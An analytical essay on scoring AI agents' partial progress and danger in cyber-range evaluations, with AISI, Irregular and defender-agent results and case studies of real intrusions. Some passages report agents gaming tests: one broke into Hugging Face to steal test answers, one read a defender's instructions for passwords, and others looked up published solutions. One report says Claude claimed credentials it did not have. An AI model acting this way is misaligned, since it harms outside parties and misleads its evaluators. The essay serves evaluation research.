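AISI's published range results show the sharpest change from failure to success on Zero Energy. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), this range tests whether a model can find and use a way through a company network when the designers planted none. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that AISI built the range with the security firm SpecterOps and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. The fictional company produces sensitive commercial research. Designing, building and securing its network took five months.

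AISI tested three OpenAI models:

| Model | Complete runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI leaves out a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra that an infrastructure fault ended. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both Astra models formed hypotheses about the network, tested them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do on its ranges before.

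The conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use. The network had automated security controls but no staff watching it or responding. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), a configuration mistake also gave the agents more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, although they still had no login credentials. AISI describes this as assumed compromise, as if an attacker had already got a foothold. The next version will test starting outside the network and starting inside it separately. In KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the NCSC warns against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

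Any partial score from these runs would have to be measured from the access the models actually started with. But if all three models started with the same extra access, the mistake can't explain the gap between them.

Thesis9 and KBY Technologies both record Sol's attempts simply as failures, with no hosts, privileges or steps, so neither shows how close it came. Thesis9 adds AISI's remark that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. If Sol had gained almost everything it needed, its partial scores would have given early warning of what the Astra models were about to do, but if it had never left its starting position, they would have been as uninformative as its pass rate.

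Evaluators could use the 23 successful runs to measure such failures afterwards. From the logs, they could combine every route the two Astra models used into one attack graph, then compute how far from the goal each of Sol's runs ended. Each run would get credit for progress along any known route. The graph would still be biased towards the methods of two closely related models, and progress along a route that only Sol had started on would earn no credit.

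Sol is OpenAI's cheaper line and Astra its more capable one, so the comparison mixes a difference in generation with a difference in size or cost. The rise from zero to a perfect record therefore can't be attributed to one generation of progress alone. If an Astra-class model from July had been tested, its result might have fallen in between.

Zero Energy also weakens the idea that scores on one range can forecast results on another. By July the leading models averaged 28.5 of 32 steps on The Last Ones, so AISI knew that models had nearly solved weakly defended networks. But its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said AISI had expected Zero Energy to withstand the models for much longer. AISI calls Zero Energy significantly harder than The Last Ones but can't quantify the difference, so there is no way to convert 28.5 steps on the old range into a chance of success on the new one.

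Every completed run by the Astra models on Zero Energy reached the goal, so partial scores can't distinguish between the models there. The models still differ in time and cost. GPT-6.2 Astra took a little over a third of GPT-6 Astra's median time and cost about two fifths as much.

### Difficulty bands and partial progress in FrontierCyber

A benchmark with many tasks of different difficulty can show improvement without scoring failed runs, because even a weak model will solve a few tasks and the pass rate can rise gradually. Irregular's FrontierCyber does this with 197 challenges on real, current software and hardware. Like Zero Energy, it has no planted flaws or expected route. The agent gets a fixed starting configuration and an objective that Irregular can verify, but no hint about where to look.

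Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* uses partial progress to adjust estimates of each challenge's difficulty, but not to score the model. Irregular estimates the difficulty before the runs, then adjusts the estimate using the solutions, partial progress and attack paths that models produce. Suppose nobody has solved either of two challenges. In the first, several runs found a real flaw and failed only to turn it into an attack, while in the second no run found anything. Both challenges have a pass rate of zero, but the first is probably easier and more likely to be solved next.

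Irregular has published success rates by difficulty band for two models, the second set in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*:

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol (%) | GPT-6 Astra (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14 | 63 |
| Medium | 15 | 30 |
| Hard | 17 | 39 |
| Elite | 0 | 0 |

These figures show why the estimates need correcting. Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, and both models did better on Hard than on Medium. Human difficulty ratings evidently don't quite match how hard the challenges are for models.

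Sol's pass rates were also a poor forecast. They were nearly the same in the first three bands, but the next model, GPT-6 Astra, gained 49 percentage points on Easy, 15 on Medium and 22 on Hard. Predicted difficulty was better in one respect, because it identified the band that would improve the most. Sol's partial progress might have been a better predictor still. If Sol's failed runs got further on the Easy challenges that Astra later solved than on those Astra also failed, that would be direct evidence that partial progress gives early warning. Irregular's records of partial progress may be enough to check this.

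If Irregular recalibrated by moving every challenge that a model solved into an easier band, the Hard band would contain only challenges that models can't solve, and their success rate there would stay low however much they improved. Irregular's results for Sol use the predicted bands, which avoids this problem as long as the predictions stay fixed from one model to the next.

Two other Irregular test suites allow a comparison between parts of attacks and whole ones. Sol succeeded in 98% of attempts at short network-attack tasks and 91% at finding and exploiting flaws, but 56% at evading detection. On long scenarios that require a whole attack, its average success rate was 28%. Ordinary failures across many stages could produce this gap, so it doesn't prove that one stage is decisive. For example, an attack with thirteen independent stages, each with a 91% success rate, would succeed 29%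 of the time.

GPT-6 Astra's results fit less well with using short tasks to predict success on long scenarios. Astra solved 20 of the 22 short tasks at least once, whereas Sol had solved all 22, yet Astra's success rate on the long scenarios was 59% against Sol's 27% in that comparison. The two-task difference could easily be chance. But once models solve nearly all the short tasks, the number solved can hardly rise further, even if the models get better at carrying out a whole attack.

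### How much ten runs can establish

Most of these range results come from ten runs per model. If a model completes 3 of 10 runs, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate is 7% to 65%; for 6 of 10, it is 26% to 88%. The true success rates of the two versions of Mythos Preview may therefore be much closer than 30% and 60%. Fisher's exact test, a standard comparison for small samples, gives a p-value of 0.37, so two equally good models would often differ by at least this much. GPT-5.5's result on The Last Ones was 2 of 10 in The Decoder's early report and 3 of 10 in AISI's later one, a difference that chance could easily produce.

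Zero Energy's results are clearer because GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, which puts its success rate on that range at 74% or higher.

Scoring each run from 0 to 32, instead of as a pass or fail, only slightly reduces the number of runs needed once some runs finish. Even if Mythos Preview's seven failures had all stopped at the same step, the gap between finished and failed runs would give its average of 22 steps a margin of about ±5. If one failed run had finished instead, the average would have risen by 1.4 steps. When every run fails, scores may vary much less, and the average should be more useful than the pass rate.

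In AISI's curves for older models, some averages come from 15 runs up to 10 million tokens but only five beyond that, so the part of the curve closest to the goal is based on the least data.

Extra runs on The Last Ones would narrow these margins but wouldn't show how models perform on other networks. When AISI estimated how fast cyber capability was growing, it left out its cyber ranges because it had only two. It instead used shorter tasks, rated by how long human experts need to complete them, and measured the length of the longest tasks that models could complete with 80% reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every 8 months, and in February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends.

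The February estimate had looked solid before that miss. The doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever model was left out. This check shows that no single past result is responsible for the trend, but not that the next model will follow it. A smooth curve of average steps wouldn't show that either, however many runs went into it.

### Evidence that would separate the two explanations

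The most direct test would be to record how far each run got on a large set of ranges that one generation of models failed, then give the same ranges to the next generation with the same tools and token budget. Suppose there are 100 such ranges, and the old model got more than halfway on 50 of them. If the new model completes 30 of those and only 10 of the others, the partial scores helped predict which ranges it would complete. If it completes 20 from each group, they didn't. Evaluators would have to finalize the partial scores before the new model runs, or they may be tempted to choose a scoring rule that fits its results.

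RangeFactory already has half of this data, from Kimi K3's runs without hints. Running a later model on the same networks would show whether it succeeds more often where Kimi K3 got partway than where Kimi K3 made no progress. Each group contains hundreds of runs, so a difference of ten percentage points should be detectable, although the four versions of each attack chain are not independent.

Partial scores could predict complete intrusions just because some ranges are easier from beginning to end, so older models get further on them and newer models finish them. The scores would still help with forecasting, because they would identify which ranges models are likely to complete next. But the correlation wouldn't show that each completed step brings a model closer to completing the attack.

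Evaluators can locate the hard steps on a single range by publishing how many runs reached each step and how many passed it. If 10 runs reach step 17, nine pass it, and only three of those nine pass step 18, the counts show that step 18 is the harder one, which an average over the same runs would hide. These counts are simple to produce on a sequential range such as The Last Ones, where the steps form a list. On a branching network, evaluators can instead count, for each action in the attack graph, how many runs had everything the action required and how many of those performed it.

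Evaluators could also start runs beyond a suspected obstacle. If AISI had started the first Mythos Preview past the office network in Cooling Tower, it could have learned in April whether the model could finish the industrial part. In a similar experiment on Zero Energy, Sol could take over from positions that GPT-6.2 Astra reached at different points in its successful runs. If Sol finished from an early position, it had lacked only what Astra did before that point. Failure even from positions near the goal would show that Sol was far from able to complete the intrusion, regardless of the partial score for its own runs.

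## Whether more access means more danger

An attacker can do serious harm without reaching the goal the evaluators chose. Run X never got near the database server, but a criminal who controlled the same six staff workstations could copy their files, or encrypt them and demand payment. Run Y ended with full control of one machine and a user account on another, which would allow less damage, but it was two actions from the database. Which run is more dangerous depends on whether the evaluator measures what an attacker could do with the access already gained or what the model might achieve on another attempt.

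The immediate harm of a held set is the most damage an attacker could do with it without gaining anything more. It can be very different from the skill the run reveals. Repeating one attack on identical machines should add little to a measure of skill, but a company with 20 encrypted machines has to restore all 20, so a score of immediate harm should count every one. Conversely, an agent that finds an unknown flaw in a machine with nothing on it has shown considerable skill but could do almost no immediate harm.

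### Disruption, theft and control of one critical system

Different kinds of harm need different measures, and the three example runs rank differently on each.

| Harm | Suitable measure | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disruption | hosts under full control, weighted by the work that stops with them | six workstations | web server | web server |
| Data theft | data that the held accounts can read | files on W, F and the workstations | files on W and F | files on W |
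| Control of the database server | distance to the goal | 4 actions | 2 actions | 3 actions |

For disruption, full control matters more than a user account, because an ordinary user usually can't shut a server down. If W runs the company's online shop, Y and Z could stop all sales, which may cost more than six idle members of staff. An evaluator who only counted machines would still put X ahead, so asset values for disruption should be based on the cost of an outage.

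A thief only needs to read the data, so full control of W gives Y nothing extra to steal unless W holds files that an ordinary account can't open. Z is closer to the database than X but has much less to steal, so distance to the goal would be a poor measure of how much an intruder could take. The reachable set, limited to one or two further actions, is more useful to a defender who has just noticed the intrusion and must decide which machines to disconnect.

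Some evaluations apply a single rule to every kind of harm. *Synthetic APTs* (2026), in which one AI model imitates five attack groups against an AI defender, counts a run as a compromise if the attacker gains domain-level control or takes at least three hosts by moving through the network. It counts a run as defended if the attacker gets no hosts, or gets one and never moves beyond it. X is a compromise under this rule. Y and Z each moved to a second host and stopped there, so neither definition covers them, although both are closer to the database than X.

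### Time, detection and recovery

A list of what the attacker held leaves out how long the attacker held it. *BlueSTAR* makes this objection to scoring defenders by the network's final state, because a defender who stops the attacker at once would tie with one who waits ten minutes before acting.

An evaluator could measure access in host-hours, the number of machines an attacker holds multiplied by the hours they are held. An attacker who holds six workstations for ten minutes has one host-hour, and one who holds two servers for three days has 144. This works for espionage, where the attacker can keep reading new files for as long as the access lasts, but it works badly for ransomware, where encryption may take only minutes after weeks of quiet access that may do no visible damage.

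*Synthetic APTs* measures stealth as the time between the attacker's first observable action and the defender's first sign of detection. This is easy to measure from logs, but quick detection is of little use if the response doesn't work.

Access also matters more if it survives the company's response. X's workstations bring it no closer to the database, but they could help the attacker stay inside the company. Suppose the company successfully cleans each compromised host 90% of the time, and its mistakes are independent. The probability that the attacker keeps at least one host is then 19% with Y's two hosts and 57% with X's eight. CyberPersistBench's tests of whether access survives a disturbance could supply a realistic figure to replace the 90%.

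The value of stolen data is harder to measure on a range because the records are invented. Evaluators can check whether an agent copied the right file, but they can't measure what a buyer would pay for a real one or how much a leak would hurt the people named in it.

### *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*: attackers against defenders

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tested how a defender changes an attacker's results. After the undefended runs on eight MHBench networks, they added defending agents to two of them, with 6 and 30 hosts, and tried three strategies:

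- one agent on a single host that seemed to lie on an important route;
- a separate agent on every host, with no coordination between them;
- one central agent with full control of every host.

Claude Opus 4.6 was always the attacker because a smaller model, alias2-mini, had captured no flags in the undefended runs. Both models served as defenders. Where the table gives two figures separated by a slash, the first is with Opus 4.6 defending and the second is with alias2-mini defending.

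| Network | Defended host or hosts | Flags taken | Minutes to the first flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hosts | none | 6 | 29 |
| 6 hosts | one web server | 4 / 4 | 53 / 38 |
| 6 hosts | all, separate agents | 0 / 0 | – |
| 6 hosts | all, central agent | 0 / 0 | – |
| 30 hosts | none | 20 | 22 |
| 30 hosts | one web server | 18 / 18 | 34 / 47 |
| 30 hosts | one database server | 20 / 20 | 26 / 51 |
| 30 hosts | one staff computer | 21 / 20 | 23 / 32 |
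| 30 hosts | all, separate agents | 0 / 0 | – |
| 30 hosts | all, central agent | 0 / 0 | – |

The published success rates for the defence are easy to misread because Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues calculate them as the share of all flags that the attacker failed to take. On the larger network, the attacker missed ten of the 30 flags without any defence, so a defence that changed nothing would score 33%. The agent on the web server scores 40%, although it saved only two of the 20 flags that the attacker would otherwise have taken. In their introduction, they describe the attacker's success rate falling from 100% to zero on both networks, but on the larger one it fell from 67%.

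The times are weaker evidence than they look. The attacker never reached the part of the network that contained the defended database server, so the model defending it can hardly have slowed the attacker down. Yet with one defending model the first flag came 4 minutes later than in the undefended run, and with the other it came 29 minutes later. If times vary this much by chance, the delays of 9 and 24 minutes on the smaller network don't show that the defence worked.

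The time to the first flag is also a poor measure of how early the attacker did damage. In the undefended run on the smaller network, the attacker captured the first flag after 29 minutes and had all six in under 30, so a flag count would have stayed at zero for almost the whole attack.

Both of the strategies that covered every host stopped the attacker completely, and the central agent cost between $1.31 and $6.41 a session. On the 30-host network, however, the defenders did it by blocking so much network traffic that every server became unreachable. For a real company, taking its own services offline like this could be worse than the intrusion, but the flag count would be the same if the defence had stopped the attacker and kept the services running. *BlueSTAR* partly addresses this by subtracting points when a defender isolates or restarts a host on which the attacker has no active presence.

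Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also used two larger exercises from a commercial provider, where they counted hosts under full control instead of flags. The defender knew the whole network, held administrator passwords and started 30 minutes before the attacker. One exercise was a company network on which the attacker discovered 13 hosts:

| Run | Hosts taken | Duration | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
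| No defender, first session | 6 | 5 h 4 min | partial |
| No defender, second session | 11 | 4 h 11 min | control of the domain |
| Opus 4.6 defending | 6 | 12 h 9 min | control of the domain |
| alias2-mini defending | 11 | 4 h 45 min | control of the domain |

Two of these runs ended with six hosts. One was a partial success in which several workstations crashed, and the other gave the attacker the power to log in across the whole domain. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues describe the drop from 11 hosts to six as a 45% reduction, but the company would have lost control of its network either way. The defence gained about eight hours, which could be enough for security staff to step in, although none were present in this test.

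The alias2-mini defender detected the attacker after about 20 minutes, while Opus 4.6 took about two hours. But alias2-mini left the important passwords unchanged and later locked itself out of its own machine, so the attacker took as many hosts as it had with no defender. Ranking the defenders by detection time would put the less effective one first.

In the other exercise, a military scenario with about 15 hosts, the attacker took nothing against either defender. Opus 4.6 detected the attacker after 32 minutes and shut it out 16 minutes later. The alias2-mini defender never detected the attacker, but the network's existing strong passwords and login limits kept it out. With no defender, the attacker had needed about 48 hours over five sessions to win this exercise, whereas the defended runs lasted less than seven hours. The network's existing protections and the shorter time therefore probably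 explain part of the perfect defence, though both defended runs ended only after the attacker had stopped making progress.

The reported range for attacker success under defence, 0–55%, leaves out the defences of a single host and alias2-mini's failure on the company network. The attacker was also noisy, even though it was instructed to be stealthy. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues acknowledge that this probably makes the defenders look better at detection than they would be against a quiet attacker.

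### Access and damage in real intrusions

Damage on a cyber range is hypothetical, so the relation between access and damage has to be studied in real cases, few of which are suitable. Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025) found in *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* that most reports of AI-assisted attacks disclose only the final impact, not the steps that led to it. Three better-documented intrusions, two of them by AI agents, show that access and damage can be only loosely related.

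| Intrusion | Access gained | Damage reported |
|---|---|---|
| Irish health service, 2021 | most of a very large network | 80% of systems encrypted, services cancelled at 31 hospitals |
| JadePuffer, 2026 | one server, then a production database server | more than 1,300 records encrypted, data destroyed |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | several internal clusters and service credentials | five datasets and some operational records read |

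Human criminals carried out the attack on the Irish Health Service Executive (HSE). The HSE took 57 days to detect it, against an average of 207 for such incidents, according to the Comptroller and Auditor General's *Financial impact of cyber security attack* (2022). SC Media reports that the security team noticed nothing until the ransomware ran on 14 May 2021. Hospital staff then had to go back to pen and paper, according to HHS, the US health department. The Stack reports that 31 of the 54 acute hospitals cancelled services ranging from surgery to radiotherapy. Recovery took 130 days, against an average of 70.

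The attackers probably had much the same access on 13 May as on 14 May, so a score based on access would have been nearly equal on the two days, though patients felt the attack only on the second. According to BBC News' *Irish health cyber-attack could have been even worse, report says*, an independent review concluded that the consequences would have been more severe if the attackers had destroyed data or hit vaccination systems or certain medical devices.

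In July 2026, the security company Sysdig reported an extortion operation that it named JadePuffer. Clark (2026), in *JADEPUFFER*, calls it agentic ransomware, meaning an AI agent carried it out. According to Security Affairs' *JADEPUFFER*, the agent broke into one server, moved to a separate production system, encrypted a database there and destroyed data. Its access was about as narrow as Y's or Z's, and under the rule in *Synthetic APTs* the attack might count as neither a compromise nor a successful defence, even though the victim lost data.

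*Перша автономна атака ШІ програми-вимагача потребувала контролю людини* (Сизов, 2026) reports Clark's later clarification that a person had chosen the agent's victim, provided the infrastructure and supplied login details for the victim's database from an earlier break-in. A skill score should leave out those login details, like any other starting access, but a danger score should include them because real criminals can buy or steal credentials before they start.

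The intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, is the reverse case. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an AI agent system that obtained several credentials and spread through several internal clusters over a weekend. The company found no sign that anyone had tampered with its public models, datasets or software. It still had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and bring in outside investigators, so wide access led to an expensive recovery even though the agent did little with it.

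*More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier on Security, 2026) quotes a later timeline from the company, which explains why the agent took so little. The agent was part of an internal OpenAI evaluation of hacking ability, and Hugging Face believes it broke in to steal the answers to the test instead of solving the tasks. The only customer content it opened was five datasets that appeared to be connected with the test. The agent's aim limited the damage, and an agent with other aims might have used the same access very differently.

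This case also shows a gap in the rule that a held set should exclude access gained through the test equipment. Under that rule, an agent that escapes from the test and breaks into a real company gets no credit for doing so. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues saw similar but milder behaviour. When defenders blocked their attacking agent, it turned to the software that ran the range and to the defender's own machine, and in one run it read the defender's instructions, which contained administrator passwords. Evaluators should leave such access out of the score but report it prominently, since gaining it may be the most dangerous thing the agent did.

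Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation against about 30 organisations. Anthropic attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group and estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. It confirmed a handful of successful intrusions, in which the attackers stole data and apparently passed lasting access on to other teams. The report doesn't give the number of machines the attackers controlled, so their access can't be compared with the damage.

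The campaign does show why a low success rate is only somewhat reassuring. If an attack succeeds against 10% of targets and the outcomes are independent, an attacker who tries 30 targets has a 96% chance of getting into at least one. The report also gives reason to distrust an agent's own account of its access, because Claude sometimes claimed to have credentials that didn't work.

These cases became public because they were unusual, so they can't show how often wide access leads to heavy damage. They do show that access to a single server can be enough for extortion, and that an agent can control much of a company's infrastructure and take very little.

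### What counts as dangerous in safety frameworks

AI developers publish frameworks that set out which abilities would require stronger safeguards. None of the main frameworks, in their 2025 versions, sets a threshold based on hosts held, steps completed or distance to a goal. Developers revise them often, so this may have changed.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has two levels for cybersecurity. A model reaches the High level if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale operations, either by automating complete operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. It reaches the Critical level if it can develop working attacks on unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of complete attack from a general instruction.

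Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 sets its threshold for cyberattacks at a model that helps human attackers with high-impact attacks enough to cause additional harm on a severe scale. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of May 2025 had no formal threshold for cyberattacks but committed the company to investigating them with outside experts. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, requires developers who sign it to assess the risk of large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks but leaves them to define their own risk levels.

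AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes capability by how difficult a task is and how long it would take a human expert. It doesn't set a level at which a model becomes dangerous, and it cautions that AISI's tests don't capture everything that determines real-world impact.

Failed runs can still be relevant to these thresholds. An agent that finds and exploits an important flaw but then gets lost has shown part of the ability described in OpenAI's High level, even though it hasn't completed an operation. For a threshold based on help to human attackers, evaluators could give one group of people the access that Y had gained and another group only the starting access, then compare how long each takes to reach the database. The time saved would measure how much the failed run would help a criminal, which neither a count of hosts nor a distance can measure alone.

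Whether a threshold covers JadePuffer depends on how the threshold is worded. A strict threshold for complete attacks without human help would exclude it, because a person chose the victim and supplied some of the credentials. A threshold for help to human attackers would cover it if the harm was severe enough.

### One danger score or several measures

Someone eventually has to decide whether a model is safe to release, and a list of measures doesn't make that decision. A single danger score would at least force the evaluator to say how much each kind of harm matters. A simple version combines the immediate harm with the harm that would follow from reaching the goal:

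danger(H) = (1 − p) × immediate harm + p × harm at the goal

Here p is the probability that the attacker reaches the goal from H before it stops or is stopped. Suppose losing the database server would do 100 units of harm in total, X could do 30 with what it already holds, and Y could do 10. Suppose also that each remaining action succeeds 90% of the time except the last one, which is harder.

| Success rate of the last action | Danger of X | Danger of Y |
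|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40 | 26 |
| 80% | 71 | 75 |

X is more dangerous than Y if the last action usually fails, but less dangerous if it usually works. The held sets are the same in both rows, so the ranking depends on an estimate of how well the agent would perform an action that neither run attempted. Estimates of harm are no more reliable. A hospital and an online shop would put very different values on six workstations, and the HSE's losses would have been hard to predict from a list of the machines the attackers held.

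Readers also can't recover the components of a published score. If they know only that X scored 40, they can't work out what it would score at a hospital or with a defender present. If the evaluator publishes the held set with the time of each gain, readers can apply their own values and recalculate the score when a better estimate of p becomes available.

Publishing a full list of machines, passwords and routes could give away the solution to a range that evaluators want to use again, and agents have already looked up published solutions during tests. AISI withholds the details of its high-risk tasks to prevent misuse. Evaluators can avoid much of the risk by replacing the names with labels, as in the example network, and stating only what kind of access each label stands for.

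The better default is therefore to publish the labelled held set along with the number of hosts under full control, the data the agent could read, the distance to the goal, and whether and when a defender noticed. If a decision requires a single number, the evaluator can add one and state the attacker, target and defences assumed in calculating it. For a range that nobody is monitoring, such as Zero Energy, the assumed defences could change the result more than any choice of weights.
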